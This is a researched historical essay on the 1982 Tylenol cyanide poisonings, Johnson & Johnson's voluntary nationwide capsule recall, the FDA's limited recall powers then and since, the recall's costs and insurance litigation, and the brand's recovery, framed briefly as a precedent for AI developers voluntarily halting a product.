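# The 1982 Tylenol recall and when companies halt a product of their own accord

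## Tylenol, its maker and the law on recalls before September 1982

In late September 1982, seven people in and around Chicago died after swallowing Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Within a week the maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled every Tylenol capsule in the United States, about 31 million bottles, although no law required it to. People who study AI companies ask about the case because it is the standard example of a firm voluntarily halting a product, and because AI developers face a similar choice when one of their models goes wrong, often with no regulator to decide for them.

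### The product

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, a painkiller known in most of the world as paracetamol. McNeil, a Pennsylvania drug firm that Johnson & Johnson had bought in 1959, began promoting it to doctors and pharmacists in 1960 for patients whose stomachs could not take aspirin. Advertising to the general public began about fifteen years later and worked very well. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), which *Fortune* published two months after the deaths, put the brand's share of the $1 billion-a-year painkiller market at 35%. McNeil's managers were confident of passing 50% by 1986.

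Tylenol brought in an estimated 7% of its parent company Johnson & Johnson's worldwide sales in 1981 and 15 to 20% of its profits, so its profit margin was between two and three times the group's average.

Those margins came from the Tylenol name. Any drug company could make acetaminophen, and two large rivals, American Home Products and Bristol-Myers, sold it as Anacin-3 and Datril. But many people had first taken Tylenol in a hospital or because a doctor told them to, and James Burke, Johnson & Johnson's chairman, told Moore that the whole franchise "was based on trust". Economists call the part of a firm's value that rests on buyers' trust its brand-name capital. Nearly all of Tylenol's value was of this kind, which made it very profitable but also meant that a scare could wipe out most of its worth without damaging the factories.

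An Extra-Strength capsule from a bottle of 100 cost about five and a half cents, which was a penny, or over 20%, more than an Extra-Strength tablet. Johnson & Johnson's explanation was a placebo effect, in which capsules look like prescription medicine and some people's headaches apparently respond to that. Michael LeConey, an analyst at the brokerage Merrill Lynch, told Moore that dollar sales of painkillers had been growing by 15 to 20% a year, largely because buyers were switching to the more expensive capsules. He pointed out that the number of headaches had not grown nearly as fast. By 1982 capsules made up 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line.

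The capsules were also easy to tamper with. Each was a shell of two gelatin cups, one pushed over the other, with loose powder inside. Anyone could pull the halves apart, replace the powder with something else and press them together again, and the result looked much like the original. A tablet is pressed solid, so it has no cavity to refill. The bottle had no seal to show whether someone had opened it between the factory and the shop, and no general federal rule required one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists its tamper-resistant packaging regulations under 1982 in its historical timeline, as a response to the cyanide deaths.

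### The company and its Credo

Johnson & Johnson had annual sales of $5.4 billion and owned 149 companies besides McNeil. It believed firmly in decentralization and would have expected McNeil to handle ordinary trouble alone. McNeil Consumer Products had its own president, Joseph Chiesa, and its own plants in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, and Round Rock, Texas. Its link to the parent's leadership was its chairman, David Collins, a former general counsel who sat on the parent's twelve-man executive committee. Collins had become chairman only a month before the poisonings, after running businesses in Latin America through devaluations and a war, and had looked forward to the new post as a chance "to win a few".

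Johnson & Johnson used its own name on only a few kinds of goods, such as baby products and Band-Aids. According to company surveys that Moore cites, fewer than 1% of consumers knew of its connection to Tylenol before the poisonings.

The group's structure matters for anyone who wants to generalize from the case. It gave the parent company, which was well hidden from the public, some reason to stay hidden, let McNeil take the blame and keep the baby powder out of the story. But it also meant the group could absorb a loss that might have crippled a firm with one product, since at least four-fifths of its profits came from somewhere other than Tylenol. Burke thought this ability to absorb losses was important. If Tylenol had been a separate company, he told Moore, the decisions would have been much tougher, and even as things stood it was hard to convince the people at McNeil that the parent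 did not care what a remedy cost.

Johnson & Johnson had not planned for such a loss. At the executive committee's annual planning review in early September, Burke, the chairman, asked what would happen if something went wrong with one of the very profitable brands, such as Tylenol. Colleagues teased him for worrying, and none of them could think of a way it might happen. The company's share price had roughly doubled in two years, to a little over $46 on the night before the news broke.

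Robert Wood Johnson, then head of the company and a son of one of its founders, wrote its Credo in 1943, shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. The one-page statement ranks the company's duties. The first is to the doctors, nurses, hospitals, mothers and all others who use its products. Employees come next, then management (in the original version), then the communities where the company operates, and finally shareholders.

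The Credo says that the business must make a sound profit, and that shareholders should receive a fair return once the company has met its other duties. A manager who accepts this ranking also accepts the prediction that, over a long enough period, putting customers ahead of owners will not leave the owners worse off.

By the 1970s copies of the document hung in offices throughout the group, but Burke suspected that many managers no longer gave it much thought. In the second half of the decade he brought them together in a series of meetings, which the company came to call challenge meetings, and told them to either commit to the document or take it off the wall. The managers debated whether a business could put customers first and still earn what shareholders expected, and they decided to keep the document. At the end of the decade the company revised some of the wording but kept customers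 at the top and shareholders at the bottom.

So the senior people who met in the autumn of 1982 had argued over the ranking only a few years before. How far the Credo explains the decision is hard to establish and still disputed. It does not mention recalls, and a manager could not work out from a ranking of duties how small a risk to customers would justify how large a loss. Moore's account, written while the company was still trying to save the brand, does not mention the Credo.

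### What the FDA could do to an unwilling maker

The FDA, the federal agency that regulates medicines in the United States, issued its rules on recalls in 1978. It described a recall in those rules as "a voluntary action" that manufacturers and distributors take to carry out their responsibility to protect the public, and as an alternative to the agency taking them to court.

The agency sorted recalls by danger then, as it does now. Under the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*, a Class I recall involves a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health. Class II covers temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote possibility of serious harm. In Class III, the product is unlikely to hurt anyone. The class affects how closely the FDA follows a recall and how widely it expects the firm to publicize it. It does not give the agency power to start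 a recall, so even a product in Class I could stay on the shelves if its maker would not act.

The FDA could ask a firm to recall a drug but had no power to issue a binding order. It made a formal request by notifying the firm, and the FDA's *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall* (1978) specifies that the notification must state the violation, the class of hazard, and the strategy the agency wanted the firm to follow.

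The 2021 edition of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, written for the agency's staff, says officials may tell a firm that its product breaks the law and recommend a recall without formally requesting one. If the firm agrees, the FDA records the recall as initiated by the firm. The manual reserves formal requests for urgent cases in which informal talks have already taken place, and says that by then the agency will generally have enough evidence to support a seizure or an injunction. A modern list of voluntary recalls therefore includes some that the FDA recommended, and the label "voluntary" does not distinguish them from recalls that firms began unprompted.

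A maker that refused in 1982 faced four possible consequences:

- **Seizure.** The government could sue the goods themselves, and federal marshals would take them from wherever they lay.
- **Injunction.** A court could forbid the firm to make or sell any more.
- **Prosecution.** Breaking the federal drug law was a crime.
- **Public warning.** The agency could tell people directly to stop using the product, and it needed no court for that.

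None of the four compels a company to recall its products. Government lawyers had tried to fill the gap by asking judges to order recalls, with mixed results. In *United States v. CEB* (1974), a federal court in Illinois noted that the question seemed novel and held that it had no power to order a recall in the circumstances. Four years later, another ruling from the same district held that courts could order recalls. It read the statute's power to "restrain" violations as covering orders to do something as well as orders to stop.

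The fullest ruling on whether courts could order a drug recall came from a federal court in New York in 1981, the year before the poisonings. Superpharm, a small manufacturer, had been selling furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys shed water, without FDA approval. The court had stopped further production and sales that January, and the two sides had settled much of the rest, but they could not agree about the pills already in the shops. In *United States v. Superpharm Corp*, Judge Costantino (1981) refused to order a recall. He reasoned that Congress had provided for injunctions, prosecutions and seizures in the 1938 drug law, but not recalls. Legislators had considered seizure harsh and added injunctions as a milder remedy, so he saw little sense in reading the injunction power to include a remedy that Congress had never mentioned.

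The government also relied on the general power of courts to do what fairness requires. It cited Supreme Court cases in which judges had ordered employers to pay lost wages, and landlords to refund illegal rents, under statutes that did not expressly authorize such orders. Costantino answered that those statutes depended on workers and tenants coming forward, which nobody would do without hope of repayment, whereas the drug law did not need such help because the FDA could seize the goods. He wrote that the government was asking the court for something "that the FDA itself cannot do".

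In September 1982, the FDA could not order a drug recall, and trial courts disagreed about whether a judge could. The available remedies were also poorly suited to a poisoning. Seizure applies to goods that break the law. A bottle with cyanide in it plainly did, but nearly all of the 31 million bottles contained exactly what their labels promised, and no one could identify the poisoned ones by looking. Even for an ordinary defect, the agency prefers a recall once a product has spread across the country, which its manual describes as generally "more efficient and timely" than formal legal action.

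This dependence on the maker is a weakness when a company won't cooperate. The clearest examples come from food, which for decades was in the same legal position as drugs. *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (Burrows, 2010), a report for Congress, describes a distributor that reportedly would not cooperate in 1997 when the FDA tried to recall smoked salmon contaminated with *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium. In 2008 another company reportedly refused at first to recall cookies containing the industrial chemical melamine, then took them off the market but said nothing publicly for weeks. These are only a handful of cases, and Burrows notes that companies typically do recall tainted products when the problem comes to light.

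### What the FDA can order in 2026

Congress has since given the FDA power to order recalls of one kind of product after another. In 2010 Burrows counted four: infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco. Food had been added by 2014. *Who can Recall what FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority is?* (Gibbons, 2014), a lawyer's commentary, discusses a case in which a judge told the FDA to have a generic sedative recalled over a patent dispute. The agency objected in its brief that it "cannot order recalls" of drugs and cannot enforce a request that a company ignores. The judge withdrew that part of the order a week after making it.

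Drugs got a partial exception in October 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA can now order everyone in the supply chain to stop distributing a controlled substance, a drug such as an opioid that the law restricts because people abuse it. The agency must first find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death and offer the firm a chance to consult. After issuing the order, it must offer an informal hearing within ten days. It can amend the order to require a recall only after offering that hearing, and not if it finds that a recall would endanger patients more than leaving the drug on the market.

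The FDA could today order a recall of Tylenol with codeine, a prescription product, because it is a controlled substance. Plain acetaminophen is not, so the agency could still only ask for the return of the capsules that killed people in 1982. It might not even call their removal a recall. The FDA now gives the removal of a product because of tampering, with no sign of a fault in manufacture or distribution, as an example of a "market withdrawal", a category it otherwise uses for minor violations. According to its staff manual, such a case may present a health hazard but is classed this way because no one has been identified as responsible for the violation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that this treatment of tampering entered the manual in October 2013, so it does not show how officials thought about Tylenol in 1982.

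Attempts to close the gap have failed so far. Rosa DeLauro's office (2022), in *DeLauro Celebrates FDA Mandatory Drug Recall Authority in the America COMPETES Act*, welcomed a clause in a large economic competition bill that would have extended this authority to all drugs, but the clause never became law. A short bill of March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, would do so mainly by replacing the words "controlled substance" with "drug" in the 2018 provision. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The FDA itself has been asking for other legal changes. Karst (2026), in *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*, lists the 27 it requested that spring. The nearest to a recall power is authority to pull a drug whose maker has not reported where its active ingredient comes from.

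## 29 September to 5 October 1982: from one lot to a national recall

### Wednesday: the deaths and the first clue

Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old with a cold, took Extra-Strength Tylenol at home in Elk Grove Village, a suburb of Chicago, early on Wednesday 29 September and died before ten. Around noon Adam Janus, a postal worker in nearby Arlington Heights who had taken the day off sick, swallowed two Tylenol capsules from a bottle he had just bought and collapsed within minutes. Thomas Kim, who ran the intensive care unit at Northwest Community Hospital, could not restart Janus's heart and recorded a probable cardiac death. When the family gathered at Janus's house to plan the funeral, his brother Stanley, who had a bad back, and Stanley's wife Theresa took capsules from the same bottle. Ambulance crews were soon trying to revive them both.

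*The Chicago Tylenol Murders*, an oral history for Chicago magazine (Zivan, 2012), places the other three poisonings on the same day. Mary Reiner, who had a week-old baby, collapsed in the afternoon, and Mary McFarland collapsed in the early evening at the shop where she worked. Paula Prince, a flight attendant, bought her bottle at a Walgreens in Chicago at about 9:30 p.m. and died that night, though police did not find her body until Friday. All seven victims had therefore swallowed the poison before anyone issued a warning, and no recall could have saved them.

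A fire officer in Arlington Heights, puzzled that three people had collapsed in one house, telephoned Helen Jensen, the village's public health nurse. She questioned Adam Janus's widow at the hospital, then went to the house with police and Nick Pishos, an investigator from the county medical examiner's office. She found a Tylenol bottle with six capsules missing and a receipt from that morning. Back at the hospital, she told everyone that the Tylenol was the cause. She recalled forty years later, in the Daily Herald's *'We lost our innocence'*, that the men there dismissed her as just a nurse.

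Pishos had overheard a paramedic mention the Kellerman girl's death. The Elk Grove Village paramedics had kept her Tylenol bottle, and Pishos asked the local police to bring it over. Both bottles came from lot MC2880. Edmund Donoghue, the county's deputy chief medical examiner, told him by telephone to open them and smell the contents. Both smelled of almonds, a sign of cyanide that only about half of people can detect. Kim had meanwhile concluded by elimination that the poison was cyanide and sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, which confirmed it at about one in the morning.

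TIME's *Poison Madness in the Midwest*, written that weekend, credits two off-duty firemen with making the connection to Tylenol. They had been following the emergency calls on their radios at home, compared notes by telephone, noticed that two of the reports mentioned Tylenol, and told their superiors. Several people probably made the connection independently within a few hours.

### Thursday: one lot

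Johnson & Johnson's headquarters learned of the deaths when a *Chicago Sun-Times* reporter telephoned at about ten on Thursday morning. According to Moore, one member of the executive committee asked whether it was a hoax. Burke put David Collins, McNeil's new chairman, in charge of the response and sent him by helicopter to the Fort Washington plant with a lawyer, a public relations aide and a security officer. Collins asked an old college roommate, who practiced law in Chicago, to go to the medical examiner's office and report back.

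Roy Dames, the chief executive of that office, told Chicago magazine that he believed he had spoken to the head of the company that made Tylenol to tell him the office was about to hold a press conference. The man asked, "Do you have to?" Dames asked if he had a better idea, and the man said no. At the press conference, the office warned people in the area to avoid Tylenol for the time being. Donoghue remembered that the office was not asking for a recall.

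Jensen wanted the bottles off the shelves at once. She called the Arlington Heights police, who at first said they could not do that, and persuaded them. By 10 a.m., the Daily Herald reports, every grocer and drugstore in the village had removed its Tylenol. At 3 p.m. the company announced its first recall, which was nationwide but covered only lot MC2880.

The FDA also issued a warning that day. Its commissioner, Arthur Hayes, told a House subcommittee two weeks later that press releases on 30 September and 1 October had advised consumers not to use Extra-Strength capsules until the agency knew more. His testimony is in the papers on an Alaskan tampering bill, along with a letter from a state senator (Ziegler, 1983). TIME mentioned only the advice given on Friday, 1 October, and called it belated. But most people near Chicago had probably heard about the danger by Thursday evening, because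 police were driving through the streets with loudspeakers and all three national television networks had the story on the evening news.

### Friday: a second lot, then Chicago

At about three on Friday morning, a telephone call woke Collins in a motel near the plant with the news that the sixth victim's capsules had come from a different lot, made at McNeil's other factory in Round Rock, Texas. His reaction was "oh Jesus, now I've got two lots to recall instead of one." He admitted to Moore that he did not see at the time that the second lot was important evidence about where the poisoning had happened.

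McNeil recalled the second lot nationwide that day. It also withdrew all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago. TIME listed three recalled lots, while Hayes counted two. The company sent half a million warning messages to doctors, hospitals and distributors, and agreed to give the Illinois police its distribution records.

At five that afternoon, police found the body of Paula Prince, the first victim to die in Chicago. When Mayor Jane Byrne heard, she called the heads of the police, fire and health departments to a back room at Symphony Center, where she was due to give a reading, and ordered fliers in several languages. At about 11 p.m. she announced that the city would take all Tylenol off the shelves in Chicago. The FDA's November rule describes her measure as a ban on the sale and use of all Tylenol products. The ban included tablets, which the company never recalled.

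Bottles from the city's shops went to a health department laboratory in the basement of a downtown office building. Petros, in *People, politics and poison*, recalls that about 80 staff worked twelve-hour shifts through the weekend, pulling capsules apart by hand and looking for crystals in the powder. His team found none, but he says in WTTW's *The Tylenol Murders Remain One of Chicago's Most Haunting Mysteries* that colleagues in the same building found a poisoned bottle from a store near the scene of the Chicago death. Hayes testified that the FDA had taken one poisoned bottle from a shelf in the Chicago area, and that the only others found were those the victims had used. The two men may have been describing the same bottle, but clearing the shops removed at least one that could have killed somebody.

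### How the company ruled out its plants

When Collins landed at Fort Washington on Thursday, he first asked whether McNeil had any cyanide there. Managers told him no. Later that day he learned that the quality assurance laboratory beside the factory used cyanide to test the purity of raw materials. The company had to correct itself publicly, and its press office told reporters on Friday morning. Moore thought the company's general openness made up for the embarrassment. But the company had lost its simplest argument that the capsules weren't poisoned at the plant, because a poisoner on the staff could have taken cyanide from the laboratory next door.

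McNeil's managers reasoned from how capsules are made. The factory mixes the powder in bulk, and machines then fill more than 1,000 capsules a minute. If someone had tipped cyanide into a mixer in an amount small enough to escape detection, mixing would have diluted it until each capsule was nearly harmless, and the contaminated capsules would have ended up all over the country. But the victims had taken capsules containing far more than a lethal dose, and all of them lived in or near one city. Other samples from the lot involved in the first deaths were normal.

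The news from Round Rock strengthened this reasoning. A poisoner inside the company would have needed access to factories in both Pennsylvania and Texas, and poisoned capsules from both would have had to reach Chicago buyers at about the same time.

None of this rules out someone opening finished capsules one at a time and refilling them at a plant or warehouse. The best evidence on that point came from the FDA's laboratory, which found that a gelatin shell starts to deteriorate six or seven days after cyanide touches it. Capsules from the victims' bottles, and from a drugstore in the suburb of Schaumburg, had only begun to deteriorate. The factories had made the affected lots in January, March and April, and had shipped two of them to the Chicago area in mid-August. Someone had therefore poisoned these capsules recently, long after they left the factory.

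Hayes also pointed out that the amount of cyanide varied from capsule to capsule, which suggests that someone added it by hand. His last reason was that one victim's bottle contained both Regular and Extra-Strength capsules, which the factories made on separate lines, and only the Extra-Strength ones held poison. This reason is weaker than the others, since contamination on the Extra-Strength line alone would have produced the same result.

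The FDA concluded that the tampering took place after the capsules reached distribution points and "most likely" after they reached the shops. That qualification is fair, because the evidence rules out the factories fairly well but doesn't show whether the tampering happened in a shop or a local warehouse. Tyrone Fahner, the attorney general of Illinois, at first suspected a disgruntled employee in the production chain, and some critics still reject the official account.

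If the poisoner had tampered with the bottles in Chicago, lot numbers were a poor guide to danger. Recalling a single lot makes sense for a manufacturing fault, because all its bottles may share the fault, but a poisoner can use whatever bottles are on the shelf. By Friday the company had good reason to think that a bottle from lot MC2880 in Oregon was harmless, and that a bottle from any lot in Chicago might not be. Withdrawing all Extra-Strength capsules from the Chicago area fitted the evidence much better than recalling two lots across the country. The same evidence weakened the case for a national recall.

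### The weekend and Monday's advice

Television advertisements for Extra-Strength Tylenol had gone off the air nationwide by Sunday 3 October, according to an ABC Radio bulletin summarized in Past Daily's *A Sunday Ambush*. The bulletin also reported that tests on thousands of capsules in California, Arizona, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas had found no cyanide.

The FDA assigned more than 1,100 field staff to collect samples and investigate reported poisonings, and in four days it tested more than 1.5 million capsules from nearly every state. None of the capsules from outside the Chicago area contained cyanide. By Monday the agency had also checked more than a dozen reports of deaths or illnesses elsewhere and connected none of them to Tylenol.

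Burke spent that weekend at Middlebury College in Vermont, where his son was a student. *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), an article in the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's that attacks the admiring version of the story, says he took his son and eight classmates to dinner and asked them what the company should do. This differs from the usual picture of a chairman directing the response from a command post. According to Moore, however, Burke had already taken personal charge of the crisis and handed the rest of the company to his colleagues.

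On Monday 4 October Burke went to Washington to meet the FBI and the FDA. He had begun to argue for recalling every Extra-Strength capsule in the country, but both agencies advised him against acting hastily. The FBI worried that the poisoner might conclude, as Burke put it to Moore, "I can bring a major corporation to its knees." The FDA thought a recall might create more public anxiety than it relieved. As the public learned that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol, Burke also wanted to protect the company's name without provoking the killer into attacking its other products.

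The FDA advised against a national recall even though it was telling people throughout the country not to take the capsules, a warning it repeated in a press release that same Monday. Its tests had found no poison beyond Chicago. The agency could lift a warning in a few days if the tests stayed clean, whereas pulling millions of bottles might have convinced people that the danger was everywhere. The detailed account of the advice comes from Burke, and Hayes did not mention the advice when he testified eleven days later.

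### Tuesday: the national recall

Late on Monday evening the FDA received a report of a man in Oroville, California, who had fallen ill after taking Tylenol. He recovered. Extra-Strength capsules from his bottle contained strychnine, a different poison. Moore describes the incident as an apparent copycat crime.

The Oroville poisoning strengthened the case for a national recall. As long as there was one poisoner working in one area, clearing that area's shops dealt with most of the danger. A second poisoner 2,000 miles away meant that the weakness was in the package, and that anyone who had followed the news could exploit it in any shop that still stocked unsealed capsules.

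On Tuesday 5 October McNeil told retailers nationwide to remove both Extra-Strength and Regular Strength capsules from their shelves, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. The recall was wider than the one Burke had proposed the day before, even though every contaminated capsule found so far had been Extra-Strength. The company also stopped making capsules, according to a *New York Times* story summarized in Ultimate70s' *Tuesday October 5, 1982* (1982). In a press release the same day, the FDA passed on McNeil's announcement and extended its own warning to Regular Strength capsules.

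Burke credited the parent company's size with making the decision easier. He told Moore that people often complain about bigness, but "this has been an example where size helps."

Johnson & Johnson's national recall covered only Tylenol capsules, which were less than half of the line. The company went on selling tablets and advertised an offer to exchange capsules for them. The recall came six days after the first deaths and five days after headquarters heard of them. By then the company had recalled one lot, then another, and had withdrawn Extra-Strength capsules around Chicago. Later accounts often get the size and speed of the recall wrong, and even the chronology in Chicago magazine says that the company recalled "all Tylenol products".

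Sources also disagree about whether Burke defied the government. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), published a year later, presents the recall as his personal decision, made against the advice of the FDA, the FBI and some of his own colleagues, and says that "Burke prevailed". In Moore's account, written within two months of the events, the FDA advised against a recall on Monday, and Burke did not announce one. On Tuesday, after the news from Oroville, the FDA agreed with him that he had to recall all the capsules.

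Moore's version is better supported. It is earlier and more precise about days, and it fits the FDA's supportive press release on Tuesday. TIME may have compressed two days into one. Burke deserves credit for proposing a national recall before the strychnine case, when the tests gave him an excuse to wait, but he didn't go ahead with it while the FDA objected. Neither article reports whether the FBI changed its mind.

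### How voluntary the recall was

Writers who call the Tylenol recall voluntary usually mean that no law required it. A company can also withdraw a product to avoid an order it expects, or withdraw one that customers have stopped buying or shops have stopped selling. The evidence differs for each case.

No federal order required a recall, and the FDA had no power to issue one. Some local authorities had acted, however, and Chicago banned the sale of all Tylenol on the night of 1 October. The shops in Arlington Heights had cleared their shelves the day before at Jensen's direction, although the police's first reaction suggests that she had little formal authority to insist. On 4 October Cook County, which includes Chicago and many of its suburbs, approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers for all nonprescription drugs. The ordinance threatened Tylenol's existing package, which had no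 seal, but it regulated only packaging and applied to every brand.

In its November rule, the FDA said that state and local authorities around the country took "a variety of precautionary measures", but it named no state that banned Tylenol, and there is no clear evidence of a statewide ban before 5 October. States could act quickly. After another cyanide death in February 1986, the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported that New York, California, Illinois and several other states had banned sales of Tylenol capsules by 14 February. The known bans from the first week of the 1982 crisis applied to shops in a small part of the country, and none required Johnson & Johnson to recall anything, even in Chicago.

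There is little evidence of a credible threat to order a recall. The FDA, the agency best placed to make such a threat, spent Monday arguing against a national recall. On Tuesday the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, asked the FDA to start drafting a packaging regulation, but that concerned future bottles. A month later Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) warmly thanked him and the FDA for their professionalism. The letter contains no hint of coercion, though this is weak evidence because companies are polite to their regulators.

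The more realistic threat was that other cities and states would copy Chicago's ban. California had an obvious reason to do so after Oroville, and scattered local bans would have been humiliating for the company and hard to manage. Burke may well have thought of this, but he did not mention it to Moore as a reason for the recall.

The company had probably already lost the market before the national recall, at least for the time being. Since Thursday, the FDA had been warning people across the country not to take Extra-Strength capsules. Moore reports that sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80%, and TIME reports that the brand's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%. Neither figure separates the days before the recall from the days after it, so some of the fall is the result of taking capsules off sale.

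Capsules were 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line, so removing all of them would by itself have cut Tylenol's market share from 35% to about 22%. The share fell to 7%, so the rest of the line, which the company never recalled, lost around two-thirds of its share. Some of that loss happened because Chicago and some retailers had removed tablets as well, but much of it must have come from customers who no longer trusted the name. If people were avoiding tablets that nobody had poisoned, few would have bought the capsules had Johnson & Johnson left them on sale.

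Sales of rival products are harder to interpret. *Tylenol scare causes run on other products* (1982), an Associated Press story printed in the Oregon Daily Emerald, reported that sales of other painkillers rose 10% in the week after the deaths. Tylenol had accounted for about a third of all spending on painkillers, so a 10% rise in sales of the others would replace only about a fifth of its normal sales. Some customers may have kept buying Tylenol that week. Others may have bought nothing, or found the substitutes sold out, since the story also reported that aspirin-free products were hard to find.

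The collapse in demand for Tylenol made the recall cheaper, because Johnson & Johnson gave up few sales by carrying it out. Most of the remaining cost came from buying back bottles the company had already sold. A company that cared only about the next quarter could have waited to see how many bottles its retailers insisted on returning.

Many shops removed the capsules before the national recall. Two large Midwestern chains, Jewel and Walgreen, withdrew every bottle of the painkiller. TIME reported that by Friday 1 October it was "virtually impossible" to obtain Extra-Strength Tylenol around Chicago "or indeed in many locations around the country". A press photograph taken in New York on 30 September, the day the company recalled its first lot, shows a drugstore clerk clearing the shelves.

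O'Dwyer's goes much further, saying that almost every store in the United States had "long since removed" all its Tylenol products by 5 October. It gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with tablets staying on the market. The FDA also collected capsules in nearly every state between Friday and Monday, which suggests that many shops still had them, though some of the capsules may have been in back rooms by then. The capsules had probably almost disappeared from shops around Chicago and from many elsewhere, but remained on sale in others, which nobody seems to have counted.

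A shop that cleared its shelves could have put the bottles back once news coverage faded, and the FDA's clean test results would have given it a reason to. The recall prevented this for the old, unsealed bottles. It also covered capsules that customers had already taken home, which the company paid for.

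## October 1982 to 1983: what the recall cost and how the brand came back

### The direct bill

Johnson & Johnson estimated that the recall cost $100 million before tax, about a week's sales for the whole group. Moore reported that most of the money went on buying bottles back from shops and customers and shipping them to disposal points. TIME put the cost after tax at $50 million. The company could deduct the expense from its profits, which were then taxed at a federal rate of 46%, so the Treasury in effect paid for nearly half of the recall.

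In *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*, Judge Barry (1986) mentioned estimates of the recall's cost from $40 million to $150 million before accepting about $100 million. By her account, the company began withdrawing Tylenol capsules, and certain other McNeil products, in the United States and seven foreign countries in the week after 30 September. It also tested the returned capsules, destroyed stock in the old packaging, surveyed consumers and ran many reassuring advertisements. Some of the $100 million may therefore have paid for the first efforts to bring the brand back.

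Johnson & Johnson earned 51 cents a share in the third quarter of 1982, down from 78 cents a year earlier. The poisonings happened near the end of that quarter, so the drop reflects the cost of the recall and hardly any lost sales. Nonprescription Tylenol products would normally have brought in more than $100 million in the fourth quarter, but Wall Street analysts expected 70% less. Sales forecasts for 1983 had been $500 million before the poisonings, and some analysts now doubted the company would sell even half that. Tylenol's profit margins were high, so if these lower forecasts had been right, the lost sales would probably have cost the company more than the recall did.

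### Why the insurers did not pay

Johnson & Johnson tried to recover the cost of the recall from its insurers. McNeilab, the subsidiary that made Tylenol, sued nine of them. One had sold it business interruption insurance. A trial judge ruled for that insurer in September 1985, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in *Mcneilab, Inc. v. North River Insurance Company* (1986). The other eight had sold liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder owes damages to somebody else. Judge Barry decided their case in October 1986.

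The company had once bought recall insurance from Aetna but had let it lapse. In 1979 Frederick Molineux, its director of corporate insurance, told the executive committee that insurers would cover a recall only at a prohibitive price, and his department told the board in its annual reports that the company had no such cover. The trial judge in the earlier case found that Molineux had also known that a member of the public might tamper with a product after it left the company's hands. Burke's colleagues could not think of anything that might go wrong with Tylenol in September 1982, although their own insurance department had already considered tampering. That month or shortly before, the company's broker offered it a policy against damage to the integrity of its products.

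McNeilab argued that its liability insurers should pay anyway, because the recall had spared them the cost of further poisonings. It relied mainly on a 1960 Pennsylvania case in which a building contractor named Leebov had set off a landslide that damaged a house. Leebov shored up the hillside to prevent further damage, and the court made his liability insurer pay for the work. Barry thought the comparison very weak. Leebov had acted in minutes, with the insurer's agent on the scene, to stop damage already under way. Johnson & Johnson had a week, never contacted its insurers, and apparently chose "the most expensive means available".

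The policy covered sums that the company had to pay "by reason of the liability" the law imposed on it, and Barry read those words to mean that liability had to cause the expense. She held that the recall "was not caused by liability for the seven deaths". The deaths had only alerted the company that bottles still on the shelves might be dangerous. Johnson & Johnson also could not easily say that it was limiting its liability, since it had denied from the first day that it had any.

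Barry then considered the company's motive. Burke had testified that the company had both moral and business reasons for the recall. At a hearing in December 1985, its lawyer said the main aim was to prevent more deaths. These statements deserve some weight because they hurt the company's case. Barry wrote that a recall meant to avoid future lawsuits would have posed a "much harder" question, though she would have rejected that claim too, so a company concerned only with the insurance money had a reason to emphasize its fear of lawsuits. But by 1985 business writers were praising Burke for acting on principle, and he had a reputation to protect.

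McNeilab also argued that if insurers pay for injuries but not for preventing them, a careless firm will let the injuries mount. Barry answered that a firm in Johnson & Johnson's position already had plenty of reasons to act. It stood to lose much of its market, and it had conceded that leaving Tylenol on sale would have been negligent, or grossly negligent, if anyone else had died. Barry thought criminal charges might have followed as well. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld her decision in *Appeal of McNeilab Inc* (1987).

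The concession about negligence raises doubt about how voluntary the recall was. Nobody had ordered it, but a company that kept selling the capsules after the strychnine case in California would have risked a lawsuit that it expected to lose. The evidence for this is imperfect, because McNeilab's lawyers made the concession in their complaint and briefs against the insurers, where it helped their case to say that the recall had prevented expensive claims. There is no record of Burke considering lawsuits in the first week of October 1982.

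### Bringing back the same name

Many people in advertising thought Johnson & Johnson would have to drop the Tylenol name and sell the same drug under a new one. Jerry Della Femina, the chairman of an advertising agency, predicted that "you will not see the name Tylenol in any form within a year", as Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) recounts. Burke rejected the name change at once. Wayne Nelson, who had run McNeil before Collins, told Moore that Tylenol would still lead the market even if it won back only half of its customers. Half of its old share would have been 17 to 18% of the market.

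The company therefore always meant the recall to be temporary. It gave up the stock already in shops and some weeks of capsule sales to save a business it expected to keep for decades.

In the second week Burke hired Young & Rubicam, Johnson & Johnson's oldest advertising agency, to poll consumers. Of those surveyed, 94% knew that the poisonings involved Tylenol. Among Tylenol users, 87% understood that the maker was not responsible, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future, and 50% said the same of the tablets. Even customers who did not blame Johnson & Johnson might see no reason to risk a capsule when the shop sold the same drug under another name.

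In the polls, frequent users were much more willing to return than occasional ones. The company decided to concentrate on its old customers for the next year or two and not seek new ones. It did not know how long to wait before bringing the capsules back. They might not sell while people were still frightened, but a long delay might let rivals take the customers for good. Joseph Chiesa, McNeil's president, complained to Moore that surveys measure attitudes, not behavior, and wanted to put the product back on the shelves and see who bought it.

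At the end of October Burke brought together 2,259 salespeople from all of Johnson & Johnson's American subsidiaries and asked them to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. They had made a million calls by the end of the year. McNeil had built the brand the same way from 1960, but only a group of Johnson & Johnson's size could have lent it so many salespeople. In television advertisements, ordinary customers explained why they trusted the brand, including a woman who remembered first taking Tylenol in the hospital after her son was born.

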